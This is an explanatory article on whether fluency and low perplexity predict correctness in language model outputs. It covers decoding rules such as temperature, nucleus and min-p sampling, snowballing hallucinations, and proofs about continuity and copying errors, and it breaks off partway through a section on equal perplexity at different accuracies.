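# How fluency and low perplexity relate to correctness in language model outputs

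## What fluency, perplexity and correctness each measure

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write this way. Their prose is almost always fluent but sometimes wrong, so readers may wonder whether fluency is any guide to correctness. Engineers can also look up the probabilities behind an answer, and want to know whether more probable answers are more likely to be correct.

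*Fluency* is how well-formed and natural people judge a text to be. *Perplexity* is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to a text, and is low when those probabilities are high. *Correctness* is whether a text is true, solves the task or is faithful to its source, according to a check outside the model. These three are easy to confuse, and perplexity and correctness each have several versions.

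### Next-token probabilities and the training objective

The unit that a language model reads and writes is the token, a word or part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a model with the input "So long and thanks for". Over a toy vocabulary of four words it assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The probability of a whole text follows from such numbers by the chain rule, which multiplies them:

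P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

When the text is an answer to a prompt, each factor also depends on the prompt. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) calls the product of these factors the sequence probability. No factor exceeds one, so the product shrinks as the text grows. A correct answer of 300 tokens will usually have a far lower sequence probability than a wrong answer of ten tokens, just because it is longer. Researchers normally report the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and keeps the computer from rounding very small products to zero.

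Developers obtain these probabilities by training the model on a very large body of text, most of it from the web. At each position, the model receives the true preceding tokens (a practice called teacher forcing) and produces a distribution over the next one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over all positions, called the cross-entropy loss. This is known as maximum-likelihood training because lowering the average loss is equivalent to raising the probability of the training text as a whole.

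The oldest language models, which worked by counting, show this objective most clearly. In a three-sentence corpus used by Jurafsky and Martin, two sentences begin with "I", so the maximum-likelihood estimate that a sentence begins with "I" is two thirds. A neural network generalises far beyond counting, but its loss still rewards agreement with the frequencies in the text. If a corpus contained a popular misquotation nine times and the right wording once, in otherwise identical contexts, the loss would be lowest for a model that gave the misquotation a probability of 0.9. Jurafsky and Martin list sentences from which a model could learn that the square root of 4 is 2, that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*, and that a professor is a "he". The loss treats all three alike, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that nothing in this kind of training can enforce that the generated text is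 true.

Probability can still be a guide to correctness, because most of what people write about square roots or authorship is right, and a model that predicts such text well will often give the right continuation the highest probability. Zenn and Geiping start from this intuition and then call it too simple. But developers usually take a base model, which has only this predictive training, and train it further on instructions, human preferences or checked results. The post-trained model's probabilities no longer estimate how common a text is. They may carry more or less information about correctness than before, and we cannot tell which from the definition alone.

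### Perplexity and its three uses

Take a text of four tokens to which a model gives the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. They multiply to 0.01. Perplexity is the inverse of that product, with a root to take out the length: 0.01^(−1/4), or about 3.16. In general,

perplexity = P(w₁ … wₙ)^(−1/n) = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁))

The right-hand form is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 3.16 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among slightly more than three equally likely tokens. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a language of three colour words. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of exactly 3 on any text. A model that gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue". The root removes the effect of text length, but perplexity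 still depends on what counts as a token, so it is hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently.

The formula accepts any text and any model, and its meaning depends on who wrote the text.

Perplexity measured on human-written text is a test of the model. Jurafsky and Martin report results for three simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on a separate 1.5 million words. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used the previous word had 170, and the one that used the previous two words had 109. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show why perplexity can rank models this way. Its logarithm, per token, is the entropy of the human text (its average unpredictability) plus a term for how far the model departs from that text. The entropy is the same for every model being compared,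 so a lower perplexity means a closer fit. That fit is only to the words, and Jurafsky and Martin note that better perplexity usually goes with better performance on tasks but does not guarantee it.

Perplexity can be computed on a model's output using the same model. People who build detectors for hallucinations (a model's false statements) use this version as a measure of confidence, with lower values indicating higher confidence. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) and *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) both use it as a baseline. It takes into account only the probabilities of the tokens the model produced. A token with probability 0.4 counts the same whether the remaining 0.6 is on one alternative or spread over hundreds of near-synonyms, although the first case looks much more like doubt about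 a fact. Perplexity also depends on the decoder, the rule that picks tokens. Always taking the top token usually gives a lower perplexity than random sampling from the same model.

Generative perplexity is the perplexity of one model's output under another model. Researchers use it mainly for diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once and whose own probability for a finished text generally takes too much computation to calculate. In the split that Franca and Tong describe, the entropy term now belongs to the generator's outputs, so it is no longer a constant, and a generator can improve its score just by becoming less varied. To show this, they wrote a program that prints the 400 most common tokens of a web corpus in order of frequency and then starts the list again. Its output begins ", the. to of and a in" and has a generative perplexity of 19.6, against 17.1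 for real text from the corpus and 20.7 for Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters. On a second corpus, a 64-token version scored 29.4, while real text scored 56.9. Presumably the scoring model can predict each token from the previous round of the list.

The usual safeguard is to also report the variety of words within each text. Franca and Tong's word list passes that check easily because it contains 400 different tokens. *Open CDLM* (2026) shows more generally that, for any distribution over a finite collection of texts of equal length, some distribution over at most three of those texts has exactly the same generative perplexity and average word variety.

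### What raters mean by fluency

Fluency scores from two papers may well measure different things. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) describes fluency as correctness of grammar, word choice and spelling, which evaluators rate on a five-point scale. *LingGen* (2024) instead asks raters how smoothly and naturally a text reads, and gives them example sentences for the points on the scale. It also tells them to disregard factual correctness, so a high score from raters who follow that instruction is not evidence that the text is true. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) reviewed work on machine translation and found that annotators almost never received a proper definition of fluency and had to rely on intuition. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) counted more than 200 terms for aspects of text quality.

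Because human raters are slow and expensive, researchers often use perplexity under an outside model to estimate fluency instead. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that low generative perplexity correlates empirically with higher perceived fluency. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found a rank correlation of zero between perplexity and fluency. They had steered several models towards a target concept, such as carrots or socks, by prompting, further training or altering the models' internal activations. A larger language model then rated the fluency of the outputs, in substantial agreement with human raters on some 1,200 samples. Perplexity was a misleading measure of fluency for both repetitive and original text. One model repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are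 a carrot", which is highly predictable but not fluent at all. Another described a sound as "like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer", which is fluent but original in a way that tends to raise perplexity.

The zero correlation may not apply to all outputs. It comes from 48 averages over combinations of model and method, and some of the methods tend to make models loop. Among outputs without loops, garbled sentences would probably still score worse than clean ones, so the claimed correlation could hold there.

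### Three kinds of correctness

A statement is factually true if it agrees with the world. An answer solves a task if it passes the task's own check, for example if the program runs or the number matches the answer key. A summary or translation is faithful if it conveys what its source contains. An output can meet one of these standards and fail another. If a newspaper article gives the wrong year for the opening of a bridge, a summary that repeats the year is faithful but false. Silently correcting the year would make the summary true but no longer faithful. Similarly, a grader that compares only final numbers will accept a solution to a mathematics problem that reaches the right number through an invalid step.

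*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a template for recording how researchers collect ratings, separates the quality of an output in its own right from its quality relative to the input. Fluency is the first kind and faithfulness the second, so nobody can spot a fluent mistranslation without looking at the original. Perplexity can be calculated without the original or a reference answer. In *Rethinking Communication Metrics*, Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026) list it among the reference-free measures, separately from measures of preserved meaning and task completion. This convenience explains much of perplexity's popularity, but it also means that any information about correctness has to come from the scoring model's probabilities.

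### How an average hides a false word

One wrong token can make a passage worthless while raising its perplexity only slightly. Suppose a 50-token passage depends on one name or date, and the model gives the right token a probability of 0.6. If a wrong token with a probability of 0.2 replaces it and the other 49 probabilities stay the same, the probability of the passage falls to a third of its original value. Its perplexity rises by a factor of 3^(1/50), or about 2 percent, which would take it from 8.00 to 8.18. In a 500-token answer, the same replacement adds about 0.2 percent. Even a wrong token a hundred times less likely than the right one would raise the perplexity of the 50-token passage by just under 10 percent.

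A harmless change of style can easily raise perplexity as much as a false token does. Replacing "large" with "capacious" may lower the word's probability by more than a factor of three without introducing an error. The false token may also be more likely than the correct one, as in the misquotation above, and then perplexity goes down.

One remedy is to score a sentence by its least likely token instead of an average, as one of the baselines in *HD-NDEs* (2025) does. The wrong token in the example would then count for 1.61 (the negative logarithm of 0.2), compared with 0.51 for the right one, but it determines the score only if no other token in the sentence has a probability below 0.2. Another remedy is to weight the tokens, which perplexity treats equally. TokenSAR, a method described in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), gives more weight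 to a token if deleting it would change the meaning substantially, so a date would count for more than a "the". But no weighting will reveal a falsehood to which the model gives high probability.

Treating the other 49 probabilities as unchanged is a simplification, since a changed word alters the predictions for everything after it. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) compared sentence pairs such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself" in four models. In their two tests of grammar and word meaning, the words that differed accounted for at most half of the shift in perplexity, and the rest came from tokens that both versions shared. A real error can therefore move the average by more or by less than the arithmetic suggests.

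### Four comparisons

Asking whether likelier answers are more often right requires specifying what they are likelier than. The question could refer to at least four comparisons, each relevant to a different practical decision.

| Comparison | What varies | What stays the same | Decision it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between models | The model | The test text or task | Which model to use |
| Between questions | The question | The model and decoder | Which answers to check by hand |
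| Between answers to one question | The sampled answer | The model, question and decoder | Which of several drafts to keep |
| Between decoder settings | The rule that picks tokens, or its settings | The model and the set of questions | How to generate answers |

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) show that choosing the model with lower perplexity does not always select the more accurate one. Zenn and Geiping cover the other three comparisons, and also distinguish switching to a different decoding method from changing settings within one method.

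A link between probability and correctness at one of these levels need not hold at another. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question a hundred times each. On the easy question, its answers have log-probabilities around −5 and 90 are right; on the hard one, they have log-probabilities around −30 and 20 are right. Across the two questions, probability predicts correctness very well, so someone with time to check only one set of answers should check the less likely set. Within the hard question, probability may not predict correctness at all. If the 20 right answers are spread evenly across the range of probabilities, choosing the most likely of the hundred answers succeeds one time in five, the same rate as choosing at random. A decoder setting that produces likelier answers to both questions might also fail to improve accuracy, if the most likely answer to the hard question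 is a particular mistake.

Conversely, right answers might be more probable than wrong ones within every question, yet probability and correctness could be negatively correlated across questions. This would happen if the model gave long answers, which tend to have lower total probability, to questions it knows well and short guesses to the rest.

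## How decoding rules turn probabilities into smooth text

Different decoding rules can produce very different text from the same model's probabilities. To compare the common ones, suppose a weak model is given the prompt "The capital of Australia is". It assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Sydney", 0.25 to "Canberra" (the right answer), 0.15 to "Melbourne", 0.07 to "Perth" and 0.03 to "Brisbane".

### Greedy choice and beam search

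Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which here is "Sydney". It takes little compute and involves no randomness, but it doesn't always produce the most probable text. Suppose the best next token after "Sydney" has a probability of 0.3, while the best one after "Canberra" has 0.8. The greedy text then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the text that starts with "Canberra" has 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20.

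Beam search looks further ahead by keeping a fixed number of partial texts, extending each with every possible next token, and retaining the extensions with the highest total probability. With a beam of two, it would keep both "Sydney" and "Canberra" after the first step and rank the Canberra text first after the second step. It would get the capital right only because the words after "Canberra" were easier to predict. Zenn and Geiping treat greedy choice as beam search with a beam of one, and note that a large enough beam finds the mode, the single most probable complete output. Practical beams are far smaller because there are too many possible outputs to search them all. Beam search became the usual decoder for machine translation, where the source sentence allows few good translations.

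In open-ended writing, greedy choice and beam search both tend to produce text that is far more predictable than human prose. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, continue 5,000 passages from the web, then measured the perplexity of the continuations under the same model. Human continuations had a perplexity of 12.38, compared with 1.50 for greedy choice and 1.48 for a beam of 16. About 74 percent of the greedy continuations ended in a repeating phrase, compared with 0.28 percent of the human ones. One beam-search sample repeats the name of a Mexican university over and over. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so text that makes every word as predictable as possible will not resemble human writing.

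### Plain sampling and temperature

Plain sampling, also called ancestral sampling, draws each token at random with the probability the model assigns it. In the example, it would pick "Sydney" 50% of the time and "Brisbane" 3% of the time. The output varies, and over many runs each text appears as often as the model's probabilities imply.

Temperature adjusts how adventurous the draw is. The network first computes a score for every token and then converts the scores into probabilities; the decoder divides the scores by a temperature T before this conversion. The effect is to raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to one:

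p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the formula squares each probability, which gives 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0225, 0.0049 and 0.0009. Dividing by their sum, 0.3408, gives about 0.73, 0.18, 0.07, 0.01 and 0.003. "Sydney" was twice as likely as "Canberra" and is now four times as likely. Temperatures below one shift probability towards the leading tokens but leave every other token possible, and as T approaches zero the rule becomes greedy choice. Users who want more variety can set T above one, which flattens the distribution.

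The decoder applies temperature one token at a time. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) uses a small counterexample to prove that this cannot always reproduce the effect of applying the same formula to whole outputs.

### The unreliable tail

The five-city example is too small to show a weakness of plain sampling. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. Most of them are absurd at any given point, but the model gives each of these a tiny probability instead of zero. If 20,000 absurd tokens each have a probability of one in a million, there is a 2 percent chance that the next token will be one of them. A passage of 200 tokens will contain four of them on average, and fewer than 2 percent of such passages will contain none.

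Holtzman and colleagues call a model's many low-probability tokens the unreliable tail, and argue that models give them too much probability in total. Presumably this is because a model sees too few examples of any rare token to learn how unlikely it is in a particular context. One absurd token can also derail the text that follows, since all later predictions depend on it. Given an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, plain sampling from GPT-2 Large drifted to cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and then to a professor's remarks about lunch. A sampled story about stranded whales included a creature called an "umidauda". Plainly sampled text had an average perplexity of 22.73, almost twice that of the human continuations.

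Temperature strongly affects the tail. At T = 0.5, the decoder squares each probability before rescaling, which makes a probability of one in a million negligible. At T = 2, it takes the square root, which turns one in a million into one in a thousand. The 20,000 absurd tokens would then hold about 91 percent of the probability, if the five cities shared the rest in their original proportions.

Tokens sampled from the tail can damage correctness as well as fluency. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) tested Mistral 7B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With temperature sampling alone, the model solved 29.6 percent of the problems at T = 0.7, 17.5 percent at T = 1 and none at T = 1.5. A solution has many steps, and one unlikely token in any of them can make the final answer wrong.

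### Rules that cut off the tail

Several decoders remove some candidate tokens before drawing one. They differ in which tokens they keep, but all set the probabilities of the removed tokens to zero and divide the remaining probabilities by their sum. This leaves their ratios unchanged, so if "Sydney" was twice as likely as "Canberra", it still is as long as both are kept.

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With k = 2, "Sydney" and "Canberra" remain, at 0.67 and 0.33. This removes the tail, but no single k suits every context. Many words could reasonably follow "She walked into the", and a small k would discard most of them. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a k of 40 would keep dozens of bad candidates, and rescaling would make them more probable.

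Nucleus sampling, or top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number of tokens varies. With p = 0.8, "Sydney" and "Canberra" add up to only 0.75, so the rule also keeps "Melbourne", for a total of 0.90. After rescaling, the three have probabilities of 0.56, 0.28 and 0.17. In the GPT-2 experiment, nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 gave a perplexity of 13.13, close to the 12.38 of human text. Top-k sampling gave 6.88 with k = 40 and 13.82 with k = 640. One of the nucleus samples still began to treat whales as birds.

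Nguyen and colleagues' min-p sampling keeps a token if its probability is at least a set fraction, usually between 0.05 and 0.1, of the top token's probability. With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold in the example is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which removes only "Brisbane". The method is meant to keep text coherent at high temperatures. In one of their examples, the model predicts the next word in a sentence about a rainbow and the dispersion of something. It gives "light" a probability of 98.3 percent at T = 1 but only 34.4 percent at T = 3. At T = 3, nucleus sampling still allows "water" and "moisture", while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

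This robustness is of limited use for getting right answers, because a user who cares about accuracy can choose a lower temperature. In the Mistral test, min-p solved 18.4 percent of the problems at T = 1.5 and nucleus sampling solved 0.7 percent, but both solved about 35 or 36 percent at T = 0.7. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, ran a much larger comparison on the same problems, with nine models in base and post-trained versions and 31 temperatures. When they tried the same number of settings for each rule, min-p's best score was generally no higher than those of the other rules. After they corrected the prompt format, min-p came out ahead for two of twelve models.

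Locally typical sampling starts from a different idea about human text. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, illustrate it with a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, yet anyone would be astonished to see it, because a typical sequence has about 40 tails. They suggest that words in natural text likewise tend to be about as surprising as the model expects on average. The surprise of a token is −log p, and the average surprise is the entropy of the distribution:

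H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The rule ranks tokens by the distance between their surprise and H, and keeps the closest ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen mass. In the example, H is 1.27, using natural logarithms. "Canberra" has a surprise of 1.39 and comes first, followed by "Sydney" at 0.69 and "Melbourne" at 1.90. With a mass of 0.8, the rule keeps the same three tokens as nucleus sampling. With a mass of 0.2, one of the settings that Meister and colleagues tested, it keeps only "Canberra". The rule is meant to avoid dull and repetitive text, even if that sometimes means discarding the most probable token.

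| Decoder | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Perth | Brisbane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Greedy choice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 |
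| Locally typical, mass 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Locally typical, mass 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last setting always gives the right answer, and it does so by luck. If the model had given "Canberra" 0.5 and "Sydney" 0.25, the same setting would always have produced "Sydney". All these rules take only the probabilities as input, so they can use what the model has learned about Australia but cannot correct it.

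### Why the text reads smoothly even when it is false

At each step, a well-chosen decoder picks a token that is plausible given the text so far, so the resulting text usually reads well. Nearly every sentence in the training text is evidence about grammar and style, but a particular fact may appear only a few times or not at all. A model can therefore be almost certain about the form of an answer and very uncertain about its content. For example, it may give a high probability to the next word being a city but spread that probability over several cities, all of which complete the sentence grammatically.

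*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports three attempts to get a date from DeepSeek-V3, a large open model that was told to answer only if it knew. The model gave "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", which were all well-formed but wrong. The variation suggests that probability was spread over many dates, but a reader who saw only one answer would have no sign of this.

No step in decoding checks whether the text is true. Some systems add web search results to the text, which can make true continuations more probable. But the decoder still chooses among tokens by their probabilities, and a false search result would influence it in the same way as a true one.

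The model's own mistakes also become part of the text it continues. Once the decoder has produced "The capital of Australia is Sydney, chosen because", the most plausible continuation is a reason for choosing Sydney. The model was trained on human writing, in which people usually go on to support what they have just asserted. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes the mechanism in terms of learned associations, with a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthening the association with further false text. The resulting explanation may be more persuasive than the error alone because its parts agree with one another.

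### Snowballing errors

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested whether models defend early mistakes with claims they would otherwise reject. They gave ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, using greedy decoding. One set was about whether a number was prime, another about whether any US senator had ever represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third about whether a series of flights connected two cities. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime, then justified this by claiming that it equals 13 × 745. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685.

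The models began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 percent of the time. On average, ChatGPT was right on 39.9 percent of the questions and GPT-4 on 16.6 percent. When an answer was wrong, the researchers extracted the false claim from its explanation and asked the same model about that claim in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent. For example, GPT-4 had named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked separately about his college, it answered Bowdoin.

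These results are good evidence that a model can write a falsehood even when it has the relevant knowledge. The exact rates are less reliable. The right answer was the same for every question in a set, so a tendency to say "Yes" or "No" could push accuracy far below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The follow-up checks covered only false claims, so a model inclined to reject any claim would have scored well.

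Zhang and colleagues attribute the first mistake to the model giving its answer before its explanation. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, does a limited amount of computation for each token. Unless standard conjectures in complexity theory are false, testing whether a large number is prime takes more computation than that. A model that opens with "Yes" or "No" therefore gives an answer before it has done enough computation to test the number, then generates an explanation to fit that answer.

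Changing the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 left error rates similarly high. Zhang and colleagues did not test top-k or nucleus sampling, but argued that these would only make an immediate "Yes" or "No" more likely, since they remove less probable openings. Beam search could in principle keep an opening that delays the answer, but OpenAI's interface did not offer it.

Asking the models to think step by step worked much better. It removed all errors on the senator questions and brought the error rate to at most 10 percent on the prime number questions and 30 percent on the flight questions. An early mistake in the reasoning could still lead to later ones. In about 95 percent of the cases that GPT-4 still got wrong, it made at least one claim that it rejected when asked separately.

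Zhang and colleagues also proposed training models on examples that give a wrong solution, admit the error, and then give a correct solution. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering, now often backtrack in this way. Users cannot turn off this written reasoning on Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The error rates from 2023 are therefore weak evidence about such models, which no longer have to answer in their first token.

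Backtracking still depends on token-by-token decoding. The wrong step remains in the text, and the model returns to it only if the decoder picks a token such as "wait" or "but". If those tokens have low probability, the reasoning continues from the error. A model could also backtrack from a correct step.

### Settings that model providers offer

People who run open models on their own computers can use any of these decoders. Nguyen and colleagues list three widely used software packages, Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and SGLang, among those that include min-p. Users of commercial models have fewer options, and the number has been shrinking.

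In 2025 Anthropic still offered developers temperature, top-k and top-p, but advised that most would need only temperature. It described top-k as a way to remove the "long tail" of improbable responses. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, Anthropic accepted either temperature or top-p, but not both in the same request. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026) records that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a developer sets any of the three to a non-default value. Non-default values can also cause errors on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, although the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them. The request options currently listed in Anthropic's *Create a Message* omit all three settings but include an effort setting, from "low" to "max", which controls how thoroughly the model works on a response and leaves the choice of decoder to Anthropic.

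OpenAI has imposed similar limits. The forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* quotes an error message that a developer received after setting GPT-5 nano's temperature to 0.1. According to the message, the model supports only the default of 1. Another forum post, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reports that more of OpenAI's reasoning models now accept temperature and top-p if the developer turns reasoning off.

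A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. This setting worked badly for GPT-2 without a cut-off for unlikely tokens. It presumably works for newer models because further training has moved most of the probability away from those tokens, though a provider could also cut them off on its own servers. Outside researchers cannot vary these settings on the restricted models, so studies that compare decoders must rely mainly on open models and older commercial ones.

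## What can be proved about low perplexity and error

Mathematicians can answer some questions about perplexity and error without access to any company's model. Their proofs hold for every model that meets certain assumptions, so their usefulness depends on how realistic those assumptions are.

### A low-perplexity model that writes mostly noise

A model can have excellent perplexity on human text and still write almost nothing but garbage. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, made this point about image models, using an argument they credit to van den Oord and Dambre, and it carries over to text. Take a good language model p and a terrible one q that emits random tokens. Then build a third model that picks one of them at the start of each document, choosing p with probability 0.01 and q with probability 0.99. The probability that this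 mixture gives to a text x is

0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x) ≥ 0.01 p(x)

Consider a mixture that takes 1 percent of its documents from a good model and fills the other 99 percent with noise. It gives any text at least one hundredth of the probability that the good model does, so its log-probability is lower by at most ln 100, or about 4.6, however long the text is. Over 1,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0046 per token, which would raise a perplexity of 20 to at most 20.09. Theis and colleagues note that the log-likelihoods of competing models can differ by thousands even for images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so nobody would notice a loss of 4.6.

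The argument works because perplexity on human text depends on how much probability a model gives to what people wrote, and barely on where the rest goes. The proof needs almost no assumptions, but it concerns an artificial model. Training would tend to remove the noise, because removing it lowers the loss a little.

The noise also largely disappears once the model has a prompt. Theis and colleagues showed that the mixture's predictions become nearly identical to the good model's after a real input, because the good model gives that input a much higher probability than the noise does. Suppose the noise is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, while the good model gives a typical real token a probability of 1/20. Each real token in the prompt then multiplies the odds in favour of the good model by 2,500. The odds start at 1 to 99 and reach about 25 to 1 after one token and 63,000 to 1 after two,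 so a user who typed in a question would almost always get the good model's answer.

A prompt would do less to shift the mixture away from q if q were fluent but unreliable. Suppose q writes as well as p and differs only in giving each true fact a tenth of the probability that p does. A prompt with no facts would leave the odds of p to q at 1 to 99, and a prompt with two true facts would only bring them to about even. The limit of ln 100 applies to this mixture too, so low perplexity on human text does not rule out a model that usually writes well-formed falsehoods.

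Good output does not require low perplexity either. A program that prints a random article from a stored collection of accurate ones never writes a falsehood. But it gives every other article a probability of zero, so its perplexity on new text is infinite.

### Why a confident copier must make mistakes

Veličković and colleagues proved a result about the kind of network used in practice. Their result relies on a property called continuity. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) established this property in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* for left-to-right transformers whose position encodings (the numbers that mark each token's position) stay within fixed bounds. Most current models meet this condition.

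Continuity means that a small change to a prompt changes the next-token probabilities only slightly. More exactly, for any tolerance ε there is a fraction δ such that changing up to that fraction of the tokens, other than the last one, moves no probability by more than ε. The same δ works for prompts of every length. If δ is one in a thousand, then in any prompt of at least 1,000 tokens, changing a single token other than the last moves no probability by more than ε.

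The proof follows the change through the network. At each layer, a transformer updates a token's vector using a weighted average over that token and all earlier ones. Because the inputs are bounded, the weights are too, so one token out of thousands can contribute only a small part of the average. But near the start of the prompt, the averages cover few tokens, and one change can matter a great deal. Pasten and colleagues show that only a small fraction of positions can change much in any layer, then extend this to the whole network one layer at a time.

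Veličković and colleagues apply this to copying. The model receives a string of bits and a stop symbol and has to reproduce the string, so the right response to "01010|" is "01010". They assume the model can copy a string α at any length, always giving the right bit a probability above one half by some fixed margin. They then flip one bit of α to get β. If the strings are long enough, continuity keeps the probabilities for β within that margin of those for α. A greedy decoder therefore makes the same choices for β as for α and outputs α, which has one wrong bit.

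The log-perplexity of the right answer, β, hardly reflects the mistake. All but one of its bits are about as probable as before, and the remaining bit has little effect on the average, as with the wrong date in a long passage. (The proof assumes that limited numerical precision keeps that bit's negative log-probability finite.) If the model copies α with complete certainty, the log-perplexity of β approaches zero as the strings get longer, though the model never copies β correctly. The wrong output also has low perplexity, since the model gives each of its bits a probability above one half. Someone using the output's perplexity to measure confidence would therefore have no warning of the mistake.

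More training may not help much. Veličković and colleagues show that as the average loss on β approaches zero, so does the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights. The one wrong bit still produces a correction, but averaging divides that correction by the length of the string.

Random sampling weakens the result. If the model gives each bit of α a probability of at least 1 − γ, the probability that it responds to β with α is at least 1 − N(γ + ε), where N is the number of bits in α. When γ + ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 90 percent for 100 bits and zero for 1,000 bits.

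### Tests of continuity on real models

Veličković and colleagues tested the copying result on a small transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits, and on Gemma 3 4B, an open four-billion-parameter model from Google. One string was all zeros, and the other was the same except for a final 1. As the strings got longer, the two sets of probabilities and the log-perplexities converged. The probability of copying the zeros correctly stayed high for most lengths, while the probability of copying the other string correctly collapsed. The Gemma results were noisy because the model sometimes predicted an early end to its answer. Copying the second string requires counting the zeros, which transformers do badly, so this pair probably shows the effect more strongly than two irregular strings would.

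Pasten and colleagues gave several models 190 zeros to continue, then changed one digit at a random position, repeating this 100 times. No model's next token ever changed. This supports continuity, but it doesn't show an error, because predicting another zero is reasonable in both cases. Their second test does show errors, because the right answer changes with the input. They took 100 Python functions, broke each by changing one token, and asked the models whether the code would compile. Llama 3 8B changed its answer for only 21 percent of the functions, and Microsoft's phi-4 for none. Larger Gemma 3 models detected the change more often than smaller ones did.

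These models had to answer with a single 1 or 0. The theorem covers a fixed number of reasoning steps, because extra steps are equivalent to extra layers. It doesn't cover reasoning that grows with the length of the input, networks with unbounded position encodings, or networks that scale their attention with the logarithm of the prompt's length. When Pasten and colleagues scaled attention this way, the model became much more sensitive to changed digits. Current reasoning models can work through a long input piece by piece, so the theorem constrains them less than it constrains a model that answers at once.

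### Equal perplexity at different accuracies

The copying result depends on averaging over many tokens, but perplexity can also rank models wrongly when there is only one token to predict. Veličković and colleagues consider questions with two possible answers. A model has accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c, its confidence. When it is right, the correct answer had probability c; when it is wrong, the correct answer had probability 1 − c. Its log-perplexity on the correct answers is therefore

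L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

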